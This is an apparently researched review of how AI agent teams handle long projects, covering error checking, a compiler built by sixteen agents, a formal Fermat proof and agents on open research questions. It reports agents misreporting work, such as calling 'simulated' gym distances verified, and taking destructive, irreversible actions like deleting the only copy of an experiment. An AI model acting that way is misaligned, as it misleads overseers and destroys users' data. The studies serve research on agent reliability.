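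Outside feedback mattered more than the agents' own vigilance. In software work, agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message revealed it. In the other computer tasks, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%, because they had no outside check on whether a repair had worked. Fresh workers would get the same help from tests, but they would also inherit any false belief their predecessors had written down, as the 41 players in Ought's relay inherited one wrong line of code.

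Agents also check their own work late. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks*, sorted the output of agents in 193 runs by purpose. Checking took up at most 14% of the output, was nearly absent early on, and peaked at the end, when it appears to do the least good, judging by the table above. The third of runs with the most checking passed 74% of the time, compared with 36% for the third with the least. This doesn't establish that checking caused the success, because an agent that gets stuck early may never have anything to check.

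Having a separate agent do the checking did not solve the problem. Shen and colleagues tested six kinds of team, whose agents went off task two to five times as often as a single agent did, mostly by repeating something another agent had already tried. Agents made up to 2.3 times as many tool errors in their first two steps on a new subtask as they did later. This is direct evidence of the risky start that would make it harmful to replace workers often. The researchers then gave every worker the original request, its own goal and a written test for success, and checked each subtask's result before other workers used it. This did better than the methods they compared it with on two programming benchmarks.

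### Which controls reach the error

Evidence of an error helps only if someone acts on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The fault that led to the failure typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of them. In one case, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In 29 runs, a problem was flagged. The usual response was a new plan that kept the false belief, and no response fully removed the error.

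Wang and colleagues then judged which controls could have reached the fault in each run.

| Control | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| A separate judge who reads the evidence that the worker ignored | 74% |
| A written statement of the goal and limits, fixed at the start | 67% |
| Rechecking beliefs against the actual files or web pages | 43% |
| A rule for stopping when no progress is being made | 40% |
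| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |

These are an AI annotator's judgements about what would have worked. The researchers did not rerun any agent with the controls in place. In 59% of the runs where they could compare the annotator with an earlier human label, the two placed the start of the fault within one step of each other.

Rahman and colleagues found that strong general-purpose models were poor at locating mistakes. The best of six found the first mistake in fewer than a third of failed runs. The researchers therefore trained a small model, Scout, on runs in which people had marked the errors. Agents then attempted each task several times, and Scout picked the most promising attempt. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a benchmark of command-line tasks, from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repairs, and from 50.1% to 53.2% on biological data analysis. This method suits projects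 with many inexpensive workers, but it requires several complete attempts, so a project of several months would have to apply it to much smaller pieces.

### What redoing a step cannot repair

In the calculation, a failed check returns the work to its state before the error. A version history can restore a program's files in this way, but the cause of the error may lie elsewhere. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an agent to the moment before its fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it, as would a new worker given the same instructions. Correcting such a fault requires going back to whoever wrote the instructions, so the project needs a checkpoint on the plan as well as on the work.

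Some actions destroy the data a restart would need. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as a success. The researchers found 65 unsafe actions in all, none of them necessary for the task. Three quarters were irreversible, and many came late in a run, when the agent was short of space.

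Almost none of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied changed anything outside the agents' workspace, so even their figure of 35 may be too optimistic for work that involves payments, messages to customers or orders to a factory. Steps like these have to be checked before the action, when the checker can judge only a proposal, not a result.

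## Large projects held together by automatic tests and proof checkers

Programs and formal proofs avoid much of this trouble because a version history can undo almost any change to a file, and an automatic check can expose many errors within minutes. In 2026, AI agents relied on such checks to finish two very large projects, a C compiler and a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### How tests replace memory

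Suppose a half-built compiler comes with 1,000 small C programs and the output each should produce, and it currently compiles 600 of them correctly. A newcomer runs all the tests and picks one that fails, a program that prints the wrong remainder when dividing a negative number. The newcomer finds and corrects the compiler's code for division, then runs all 1,000 tests again. If 601 now pass, including the original 600, the newcomer saves the change and leaves.

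The newcomer did not have to know who wrote the division code or what anyone planned to do next. The list of failures served as the plan, since every item on it needed doing. The newcomer also needed to know much less about what other people's work depended on, because a change that broke that work would usually make a passing test fail. The reading-in time *r* shrinks to the time it takes to understand one failure, which may be an hour even if understanding the whole compiler would take a month.

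The scheme works only if workers cannot weaken the tests to suit their own code, the tests cover most of what matters, and failures can be repaired one at a time. Suppose each stint adds one working feature but breaks, on average, one in 1,000 of the features that already work. Without tests, the compiler stops improving at 1,000 working features, because each stint then breaks as many as it adds. If tests expose nine in ten breakages and the worker repairs them before leaving, the limit rises to 10,000. Features that no test covers still break at the original rate.

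### A compiler written by sixteen agents

Nicholas Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes how he set 16 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a C compiler in early 2026. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by saving a text file, named after the task, in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system made the second one choose another. When an agent finished, it merged in the others' changes, uploaded its own and deleted the claim. A loop then started a new session with no memory of the last one.

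Carlini used no orchestrator, and the agents could not message each other. In each session, an agent usually picked the next most obvious problem and updated the progress files for later sessions. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. If all 16 agents ran around the clock, the average session lasted less than three hours.

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to make it compile a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite. The method stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because compiling it is in effect one giant test. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

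Carlini solved this with GCC, the standard open-source C compiler. A new test compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the agents' compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files compiled by the agents' compiler, and an agent could narrow it down by compiling more of them with GCC. Halving the remaining files each time finds one faulty file among 2,000 in 11 builds. The agents could then repair different files in parallel. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took a further search.

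The finished compiler has 100,000 lines of code. It can build a working Linux for three kinds of processor, several other large programs, and the game Doom. On ordinary PCs it relies on GCC for a small part of the kernel that runs at start-up, because its own version exceeded 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still faulty, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. He judged the code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write.

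The programs the compiler produces are also slow. Even with every optimisation switched on, they are less efficient than those GCC produces with none. A commenter on Greenblatt's post about large software tasks complained that the agents had built only the easy parts, copied the hard ones and ended up with something over 100,000 times slower than a real compiler. That figure presumably comes from an extreme case, because a computer that normally starts in ten seconds would take more than eleven days at that rate. The charge of copying is harder to assess, because the agents had no internet access but the model had probably seen the code of existing compilers in training.

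A likely reason for the slow output is that efficient output depends on many stages working together, starting with what the intermediate representation records, and no single small fix can achieve that. A missing test does not explain the slowness, because speed is easy to measure. Carlini had also settled part of this design himself by asking for a standard textbook form of intermediate representation, in which each variable is assigned a value only once, though he left the details to the agents.

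He put most of his effort into the tests. He collected test suites, watched for the mistakes the agents were making and wrote new tests to catch them. When new features began to break old ones near the end, he tightened the rules for accepting changes. One person with a view of the whole project stayed throughout and passed on what he learned through the tests.

### What Greenblatt's runs show about splitting

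Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research reports similar results from two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. His agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. In one project, they came close to or beat a large commercial program in some respects, but left bugs and omitted features. In the other, they seemed likely to produce something impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source equivalent. The code quality was low, although he later found ways of working that he expected to make it mostly acceptable.

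He spent an hour or two writing guidance on goals, measurements and tools, much of which he reused for other tasks. He also had to remind the agents of their priorities, urge them to continue when they stopped before the work was done, and tell them to clean up their code. He expected 15 minutes of human advice a day to help a lot, because many of the agents' mistakes were obvious even to someone who barely knew the project.

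Greenblatt argues that an agent can write a set of tests and then keep improving its work against them, so one bad decision seldom ruins the project. Different agents can write separate sets of tests, which reduces the risk that the tests repeat the mistakes in the code. He also sorted tasks into three levels by how easy they are to check.

| Level | Who can check the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
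| 1 | The agent itself, cheaply, while it works | Copying the behaviour of an existing program |
| 2 | The developers, when they train or test the model, but not the agent while it works | A puzzle whose answer only the examiner has |
| 3 | Nobody, without much effort | Judging whether a research direction is promising |

The examples are illustrations and did not come from him. He thought agents' performance drops much more from the first level to the second than from the second to the third.

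The commenter who proposed the decomposed time horizon thought these successes were mainly evidence that the tasks split well, and much weaker evidence about whether the AI could plan and carry out a year's work that does not split. On this view, agents should do less well on tasks that can't be divided among many newcomers.

Carlini's compiler fits this reading closely, since about 2,000 sessions built it and each ended within hours. If a human newcomer needed a full day to do the work of each session, the compiler would take about nine person-years, which is wasteful but well within Greenblatt's cap of 100 times the normal labour. The compiler's faults also match what the commenter expected from many short-term workers, and Greenblatt agreed that his own software mostly worked by dividing tasks.

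Greenblatt's levels also offer some evidence that checking during the work matters more than training. Developers can train a model on tasks at both of the first two levels, but the agent can check its own work as it goes only at the first. If training were the main reason for the successes, agents should do nearly as well at the second level. Greenblatt saw a large drop instead, which suggests that the checking matters more, and checking is what lets a newcomer contribute. This evidence rests on one researcher's impression, and nobody seems to have tested the idea by hiring a crowd of people to do the work.

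Easy verification did not help with every task. Greenblatt also gave his agents an AI research problem with results that were easy to check, but the task was to improve something people had already optimised well. The agents made about as much progress as an expert would in a few days to a little over a week. They mostly tried small adjustments, and were poor at finding good ideas and choosing among them. He expects similar trouble with software that depends on clever algorithms or on many processes running at once, because many small repairs cannot produce it.

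### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Formalising a proof of the theorem means rewriting that proof in a language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. This is valuable because mathematicians can miss an error for months. Wiles announced his proof in June 1993, and two months later a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took him about a year to repair.

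In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete formal proof. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, using an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The proof has about 29,500 theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, and the agents generated about six billion tokens.

The first attempts failed after some progress, when the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped cooperating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated each other's work. Lean was available throughout, so an excellent checker was not enough. An agent could use it to check a proof, but not to find out which theorem to prove next or whether another agent was already proving it.

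The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform by Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, and colleagues at Columbia University. The platform stores the statement of each theorem separately from its proof (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Prove2Me*). An agent may prove a theorem by assuming statements that nobody has proved yet. Lean checks that the theorem follows from them, and each assumption becomes a new problem for any agent to take. When agents have proved all the assumptions, the platform marks the original theorem as proved.

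One example is a 2019 theorem about the corners of a many-dimensional cube. A short proof derives it from a few facts about matrices, including a classical theorem of Cauchy's. Someone can prove Cauchy's theorem using only linear algebra, without knowing that the project concerns cubes, and that proof can be checked separately.

Other agents depend only on a theorem's statement, which nobody can edit after its author submits it, so a new proof never disturbs their work. This is a form of what Parnas called information hiding. When agents share ordinary Lean files, a change to one proof forces the computer to recheck every file that builds on it, so large teams have had to merge their changes one at a time through a single queue.

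Chen and colleagues compare six agents on Prove2Me with an earlier swarm of 30,000 agents. The swarm formalised a textbook in 130,000 lines for about $100,000. The six agents formalised a different textbook in 151,000 lines, using subscriptions that cost about $400. Subscription prices are not comparable with metered computing costs, and the six agents used newer models, so the platform explains only part of the improvement.

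### Who chose the lemmas

In the Fermat project, agents used a shared graph of statements to find those that still needed proofs, and any agent could split a statement into smaller ones. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that other agents usually checked whether a new statement was true before anyone worked on it. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma after reasoning about a case in general terms. Another agent calculated that case, found a counterexample and blocked the lemma before anyone tried to prove it.

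A bad choice of lemmas could waste labour but could not make the final result false, because Lean will not accept a proof of a false lemma, and any proof that relies on one can't be completed. People therefore only had to check that the final statement, a single line they wrote themselves, meant what they intended. In most engineering projects, by contrast, a bad division of the work can leave a fault in the product.

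The agents were poor at predicting how long work would take. They marked one step as "weeks", but it took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the difficult part. On another day, the shared plan listed one to three weeks for the rest of an argument, and the agents finished it that evening. These errors did little harm because the next agent could still look up which statements were unproved.

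Checking each theorem separately could not rule out circular arguments. If the proof of theorem A assumes B and the proof of B assumes A, each step is correct but neither theorem is proved. Anthropic's team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single project, which would have failed if the argument had been circular.

The agents worked from a 1995 account of Wiles and Taylor's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, and adapted 106 files from earlier formalisation projects. During the run, humans guided them only by occasionally setting priorities, such as getting one major theorem done soon. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, checked the result himself. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he calls the result important evidence of what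 automatic formalisation can do, but says it adds essentially nothing to the mathematics.

Formalising the existing proof still took a great deal of work. A proof for human readers leaves out many steps and relies on centuries of published results, most of which nobody had formalised. The agents had to work out how to divide each large step into thousands of small ones, but they did not have to discover the large steps, which had taken Wiles years.

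### The same theorem with a thousand agents

Two months later, an Anthropic team tested whether agents could repeat the proof without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers. The lead was told to split the problem and assign the parts. Helpers claimed tasks, shared notes and recorded finished work in an ordinary database. Each helper wrote proofs on its own branch (a separate line of changes to the code) and asked to merge them into a common version, where a grader checked them.

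The researchers gave the agents the theorem and 59 intermediate statements to prove. They also supplied the definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the classical argument and 47 lemmas that the September agents had already proved.

| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
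| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Tokens generated | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Shared record | Prove2Me's graph of theorems | Database and common code |
| Human guidance during the run | Occasional priorities | None, apart from 19 automatic reminders of the time left |

Earlier work on one shared machine had run out of memory, disk space or processing power at about 100 agents, so each of the 1,000 agents got its own virtual machine. Because of the database, the lead did not have to pass on every message.

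A general database and a common body of code were enough for a newer model, which weakens the idea that the September success depended on a specialised platform. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the team's organisation, because the model was better and the 47 lemmas saved some work. The 59 milestones matter more, since they gave the lead a way to divide the project that was known to work. An orchestrator on an unsolved problem would have to guess at the milestones, and might discover only after months that one was false or useless.

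The agents were not strictly short-horizon workers either, since the lead worked on the project from start to finish and helpers could stay on after one task. This continuity probably mattered less than it would in a design project, because the shared record held the statements, finished proofs and notes.

### What the checks miss

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what a mathematician intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of the proved statements had the intended meaning. Prove2Me reduces this risk by having people check only the main theorem, its definitions and the milestones. A separate AI that has not seen the original text first translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the translation with the original. Proof checkers can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof”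 of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since fixed, that let Lean accept a bogus short proof. Anthropic had run its proof through a second checker with separately written code, a sensible precaution against such bugs.

A correct proof can also be hard to maintain. When Anthropic later asked Claude to assess the September proof, Claude reported that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files were exact copies of material elsewhere in the project, and that more than 300 files restated the same basic lemma. Agents had proved each theorem in isolation, so an agent that needed a small fact often proved it again. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean and its mathematics library, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs. Buzzard found that the project took nearly 20 times as long to compile as the mathematics library.

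This kind of decay is less serious if labour is cheap, because every broken file produces an error message, so a newcomer can repair it and check the repair, just as with a failed test. Duplication still multiplies the number of repairs. The November proof was a seventh as long, so agents working on common code may be able to avoid duplication on the September scale, though the newer model and the supplied lemmas may explain some of the difference.

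Poor quality in ordinary software often produces no error message. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early that year, attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The model's changes passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR examined 15 of the changes by hand and found that the projects could not have accepted any of them as they stood.

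| Problem | Among 11 changes that failed the tests | Among 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of quality | 64% | 50% |

METR found that passing the tests was good evidence that a change's main function worked, but little evidence that the rest was sound. It estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to bring a passing change up to standard, about a third of the time the original developer had spent on the whole task. These are rough judgements by people who did not maintain the projects, only four changes had passed, and the model is long out of date. Both projects also have unusually strict standards. But METR later found a similar problem with repairs that passed SWE-bench Verified,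 many of which maintainers would have rejected.

METR thought it possible but somewhat unlikely that documentation and tidy code will matter less when AIs do most of the programming. Both matter especially to short-horizon workers. A worker who stays can remember what an awkward piece of code does, but a newcomer has to work it out, so poor code means everyone who follows needs longer to get up to speed. A missing test is even worse for them, because the next worker can break the feature without knowing it.

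A project can turn some of these standards into checks. A program can reject badly formatted code or count duplicated lines. Carlini assigned separate agents to merge duplicates, improve the design and write documentation. It is much harder to write a check for the fault Naur described, where a change works but ignores a facility the program already has.

Carlini's compiler shows how such faults can add up. Late in the project, new features and repairs often broke existing features, and he could not fully overcome several of the compiler's limitations despite trying hard. He thought it had nearly reached the limit of what the model could do. The code itself may have contributed to that limit, since each change to a tangled program is more likely to damage something else. If the share of working features that each stint breaks doubles, the limit in the earlier calculation halves, and a project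 already close to the old limit starts to lose features faster than its workers can add them.

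## Research goals that change as the work proceeds

The agents that built the C compiler and formalised Fermat's Last Theorem worked toward goals that did not change. In research, a result often changes the question, so the subtasks a coordinator has already assigned address the old one, which no longer matters.

In *Concept Discovery in a Scientific Domain* (1993), the psychologist Kevin Dunbar describes an experiment designed around a change of goal. He gave students a computer simulation based on François Jacob and Jacques Monod's work on how bacteria control some of their genes. The students first learned about a gene that switches other genes on. They then had to discover how another set of genes controls the production of an enzyme, and they usually began by looking for one that switched it on. The simulation contained no such gene. Instead, some of the genes blocked the enzyme's production,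 so bacteria that lacked them made it when they should have made none. The students who found this mechanism had set themselves the new goal of explaining the unwanted enzyme, while those who kept looking for a gene that switched production on did not find it.

Suppose a coordinator had split the original question in advance and asked one worker per gene, "Does this gene switch on the enzyme?" Every worker would have correctly answered "no". The important finding was that production went up when a gene was missing, and the coordinator would have learned this only if a worker had thought it worth mentioning.

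### Searching for a theory and a test at the same time

David Klahr and Dunbar had earlier described discovery as a search through two spaces at once, one of possible hypotheses and one of possible experiments. A hypothesis suggests which experiments are worth running, and their results suggest new hypotheses. *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (Klahr and Dunbar, 1988) tested the idea with BigTrak, a toy vehicle that carries out a programmed list of moves. Twenty university students learned the ordinary keys and then had to find out what a key marked RPT did when followed by a number.

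RPT 2 repeats the last two steps once, so the number selects a part of the program. Most students first guessed that it set how many times to repeat the whole program or its last step. Nineteen of the twenty worked out the correct rule. Klahr and Dunbar classed seven as theorists, who hit on the right kind of hypothesis and then tested it, and thirteen as experimenters, who abandoned their early guesses and tried things until they saw a pattern. The theorists needed about half as many experiments.

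A coordinator who split this problem early could easily go wrong. For example, the coordinator might ask a worker to choose between the two popular guesses. If the worker writes a three-step program ending in RPT 1, the vehicle repeats only the last step, which rules out one guess and seems to confirm the other. The coordinator then hands out ten follow-up tasks on how the key repeats the last step. Anyone who tests the key with the number 1 gets another apparent confirmation. The first worker to try RPT 2 sees the last two steps repeated once each, and most of the other tasks become pointless.

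In a second study, Klahr and Dunbar asked ten more students to list possible hypotheses before touching the vehicle. These students needed far fewer experiments, so planning ahead can help. But a key on a toy has a limited number of possible functions, and a student can think of most of them in a few minutes.

### Surprises in four laboratories

Dunbar also wanted to see how working scientists react to surprises, so he spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories and recorded their meetings. Analyzing these recordings in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (2004), Fugelsang, Dunbar and colleagues counted 417 results, 223 of which the scientists had not predicted. The scientists first blamed 88% of these unexpected results on a problem with the method, such as a contaminated sample. They began to change their theories mainly when an unexpected result kept coming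 back.

It is sensible to suspect the method first, because many surprising laboratory results really are mistakes. But a worker who runs one experiment and leaves sees only one surprise and may write "test failed, repeat" in the notes, and the next worker may do the same. Newman's weak hints at Google Docs had this problem too, though an experimental surprise is a measurement, so it has at least some chance of being recorded in the files.

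Most unexpected results don't change the research question, but the few that do can be enough to upset a plan. If only a tenth of the unexpected results in Dunbar's laboratories changed the question, that would be about one in twenty of all results. A coordinator who assigned twenty experiments at once would then have about a one in three chance of finishing them without the question changing.

These figures come from one field and from laboratories that Dunbar chose because they were very good. Scientists also bring unexpected results to meetings more readily than routine ones, which may inflate the share of surprises. The scientists also divided their work. Each ran separate experiments, and the group could combine the results once a week because everyone came back the following week.

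### Plans that the work has to fill in

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, questioned whether people follow plans the way a machine follows a program. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she filmed pairs of people using a large photocopier with a computerised help system. The system contained a plan for every copying job and inferred the users' place in it from the few things it could sense, such as a pressed button or an open cover. When users did the expected thing for the wrong reason, the system continued as if they had understood. Users took its next instruction as a comment on what they had just done.

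Suchman compared a plan to a canoeist's idea of how to get through a set of rapids. The canoeist studies the river and chooses a route, then reacts to the water once on it. The plan still helps by putting the canoeist in a good position to react. In her view, a plan is a resource for action and does not determine it. Simon disagreed with much of this, and he and Alonso Vera replied in *Situated Action* (1993) that a program can also store a rough plan and adjust to what it finds, so reacting to circumstances is no argument against planning.

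Both views are reasons not to give a short-horizon worker only a list of steps. A worker who meets a situation the list doesn't cover has to know the purpose of the steps, but the more of that purpose the instructions explain, the less self-contained the subtask is. The online teams Retelny studied had this difficulty with their fixed workflows.

For some problems, nobody can write down the purpose beforehand. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, two planners at Berkeley, called these wicked problems, meaning tricky, not evil. How someone formulates a wicked problem depends on the solution they have in mind. A planner who wants to reduce poverty might attribute it to low incomes, weak regional economies, poor schooling or bad health, and each diagnosis suggests a remedy. To list all the information needed, the planner would first have to think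 of every possible solution. Simon made a related argument about the architect's house in the same year.

Rittel and Webber did not have science in mind when they described wicked problems. Their examples of the contrasting "tame" problems included solving an equation and working out the structure of an unknown chemical compound. They also thought that a wicked problem allows no trial runs, since a city cannot build a motorway to see whether it works and then remove it without consequences. Trial runs are much easier in software. The designer of a compiler's intermediate representation may not understand the problem until somebody has tried a solution, but can throw that solution away and try again. Such a design is harder to split into tasks, but it can be done if somebody learns from the discarded attempt.

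### When the objective leads the wrong way

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, two AI researchers, go further and argue that an ambitious objective can make a search worse. They tested this in *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) with simulated robots in a maze. A program generated robots with small neural networks as controllers, let each one drive for a fixed time, and bred the next generation from the best. One version scored robots by how close they ended up to the exit. The other ignored the exit and rewarded robots for ending up somewhere new. It measured novelty as the average distance from the robot's final position *x* to the nearest *k* final positions of other robots, past and present:

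novelty(*x*) = (1/*k*) × (dist(*x*, *y*₁) + … + dist(*x*, *y*ₖ)).

In the harder maze, a dead end came close to the exit. When the search rewarded closeness to the exit, robots that drove into the dead end scored well, and their descendants stayed there. That version found the exit in three of 40 runs, while novelty search found it in 39.

Stanley and Lehman think the steps that lead to important inventions don't resemble those inventions, so anyone who judges each step by how closely it resembles the goal will reject the right ones. On Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing among variations, Stanley bred a picture of a car from an alien's face, whose eyes moved down and became the wheels.

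One objection is that the problem was the robots' score rather than their goal. If the program had measured distance along the corridors, the dead end would have scored badly and the goal would have helped. Stanley and Lehman can answer that nobody knows the route to an ambitious goal, so nobody can measure distance along it. That is true of much research, but not of rebuilding a known kind of compiler. Stanley and Lehman do not object to modest goals whose steps people already understand.

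Novelty search also had an easy space to explore. *Novelty Search: A Theoretical Perspective* (Doncieux and colleagues, 2019) argues that it comes close to sampling all reachable behaviours evenly. If final positions fall on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, there are 10,000 to cover. If a behaviour has ten such dimensions, there are as many squares as there were combinations on Simon's safe, which is too many to cover evenly. *When Novelty Is Not Enough* (Cuccu and Gomez, 2011) argues that large spaces call for a mixture of novelty and the ordinary objective. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the maze's outer wall, robots could keep finding new places forever, and novelty search nearly always failed too.

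If Stanley and Lehman are right about a project, no coordinator can divide it into tasks by working backwards from its goal. Short-horizon workers could still contribute, since the maze search succeeded even though no robot had a goal or a memory. The program only had to keep a record of where robots had been.

### Whether only the planner has to remember

People who favour splitting can reasonably reply that a project's goal doesn't have to stay fixed for months. A planner can hand out small subtasks, look at the results, and change the plan as often as necessary. Only the planner has to remember what the project is for and what the work has shown so far. Short subtasks even make changing the plan easier, since cancelling a two-hour task wastes at most two hours of work.

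A rough calculation shows when this works. Suppose the question changes on average once every *C* hours of work, and the planner reviews the plan every *P* hours, which takes *R* hours each time. Work done between a change and the next review is wasted, and that is *P*/2 hours on average. The loss for each hour of work is then

*R*/*P* + *P*/(2*C*),

and it is smallest when *P* = √(2*RC*). If the question changes every 100 hours and a review takes two, the planner should review every 20 hours, and the loss is 20 hours for every 100 of work. That is a small price if labour is cheap.

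The result depends heavily on the planner staying. If a newcomer does each review and needs 17 hours to catch up, *R* rises to 19 hours, the best interval between reviews is about 62 hours, and the loss triples to 62 hours per 100. So the scheme works best with one member who has a long horizon, which some of its supporters hoped to avoid.

The calculation also assumes that the planner notices the change at the next review. If workers report only the answers to their own questions, the planner may not notice until after several odd results. A 50-hour delay adds 50 lost hours to every 100 hours, however often the planner reviews the plan. The planner has to recognise surprises as well as remember the goal, and there is some evidence on how well AI models do each.

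### Instructions that arrive in pieces

The simplest test keeps the goal fixed and reveals it gradually. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then supplies one fact per turn. A model that is given the melting rate last may already have answered three hours and must then change its answer to five.

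Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores fell by an average of 39% when the instructions came in pieces rather than all at once. Even two pieces were enough to lower scores. The models' best runs were only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. Models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full answer too early, and then build on it.

Laban and colleagues checked whether the splitting had lost information and whether repeating the pieces would help. The scores are averages over four of the tasks.

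| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All at once, as a list of the pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, with everything repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

A fresh model given the full list did much better than one that had been through the conversation and then received the same list, because the second model's early answers were still in its context. This result favours short-horizon workers. When a goal changes, a planner may do better to write out the current goal in full and give it to a new worker than to correct one that has been following the old goal.

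Later work finds that the problem has shrunk for some models but not gone away. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested models on goals that change. Their simulated users added details, changed earlier ones (a restaurant in New York becomes one in Brooklyn), and switched to a related task, making each kind of change twice. The final request always matched the original benchmark question, so the ordinary grader could mark the answer.

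| Task | GPT 5.5, asked once | GPT 5.5, goal changes | Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked once | Gemini 3.1 Pro, goal changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99.0% | 80.5% | 98.0% | 82.0% |
| Database queries | 80.0% | 71.0% | 75.0% | 72.0% |
| Web research | 65.0% | 57.0% | 51.0% | 40.0% |
| Software repair | 86.0% | 80.0% | 86.0% | 84.0% |

The software results come from 50 problems, so a drop of six points is three problems. Three other models fell to zero on software. Tack and colleagues attribute this at least partly to agents using up their 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on exploring the code.

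*SEQUOR* (2026) finds that models follow constraints less well when they receive them one after another than when they receive them all at once. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models by adding requirements to each program over eight rounds. Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of the programs lost something that had worked earlier, and later rounds rarely restored it. Rerunning the earlier tests after each round would expose many of these losses, as it did for Carlini's agents.

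Restating the goal seems to be a good remedy where possible. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering. At least one model kept nearly all its accuracy when the question came in pieces, and with some search methods, merging the conversation into a single question restored all the lost accuracy.

In all these experiments, the user knows the goal and announces every change, sometimes with a phrase like "Wait, I forgot to mention". A biologist whose bacteria make an enzyme at the wrong time gets no such message. The experiments measure the worker's side of the problem, which is whether a model can keep up with a goal that someone else changes, but they provide little evidence about the planner's side.

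### Open research questions given to agents

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the planner's side more directly. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for experiments. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data fed to a certain kind of model has drifted from what is expected. The researchers who wrote the papers, having spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' write-ups.

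The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents went wrong mostly in how they responded to results. The agent on the drift question considered six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours, based on small tests, with more than 100 hours left. It then changed the goal and argued that no such detector could exist, a conclusion one author called "a huge leap". The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The agents repeatedly consulted AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections the human authors later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither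 started over, although each could have launched a fresh copy of itself that had no record of the failed attempts.

The biologists Dunbar studied blamed the method when a result contradicted their theory, and gave up the theory only after repeated contradictions. These agents abandoned good ideas after a weak test.

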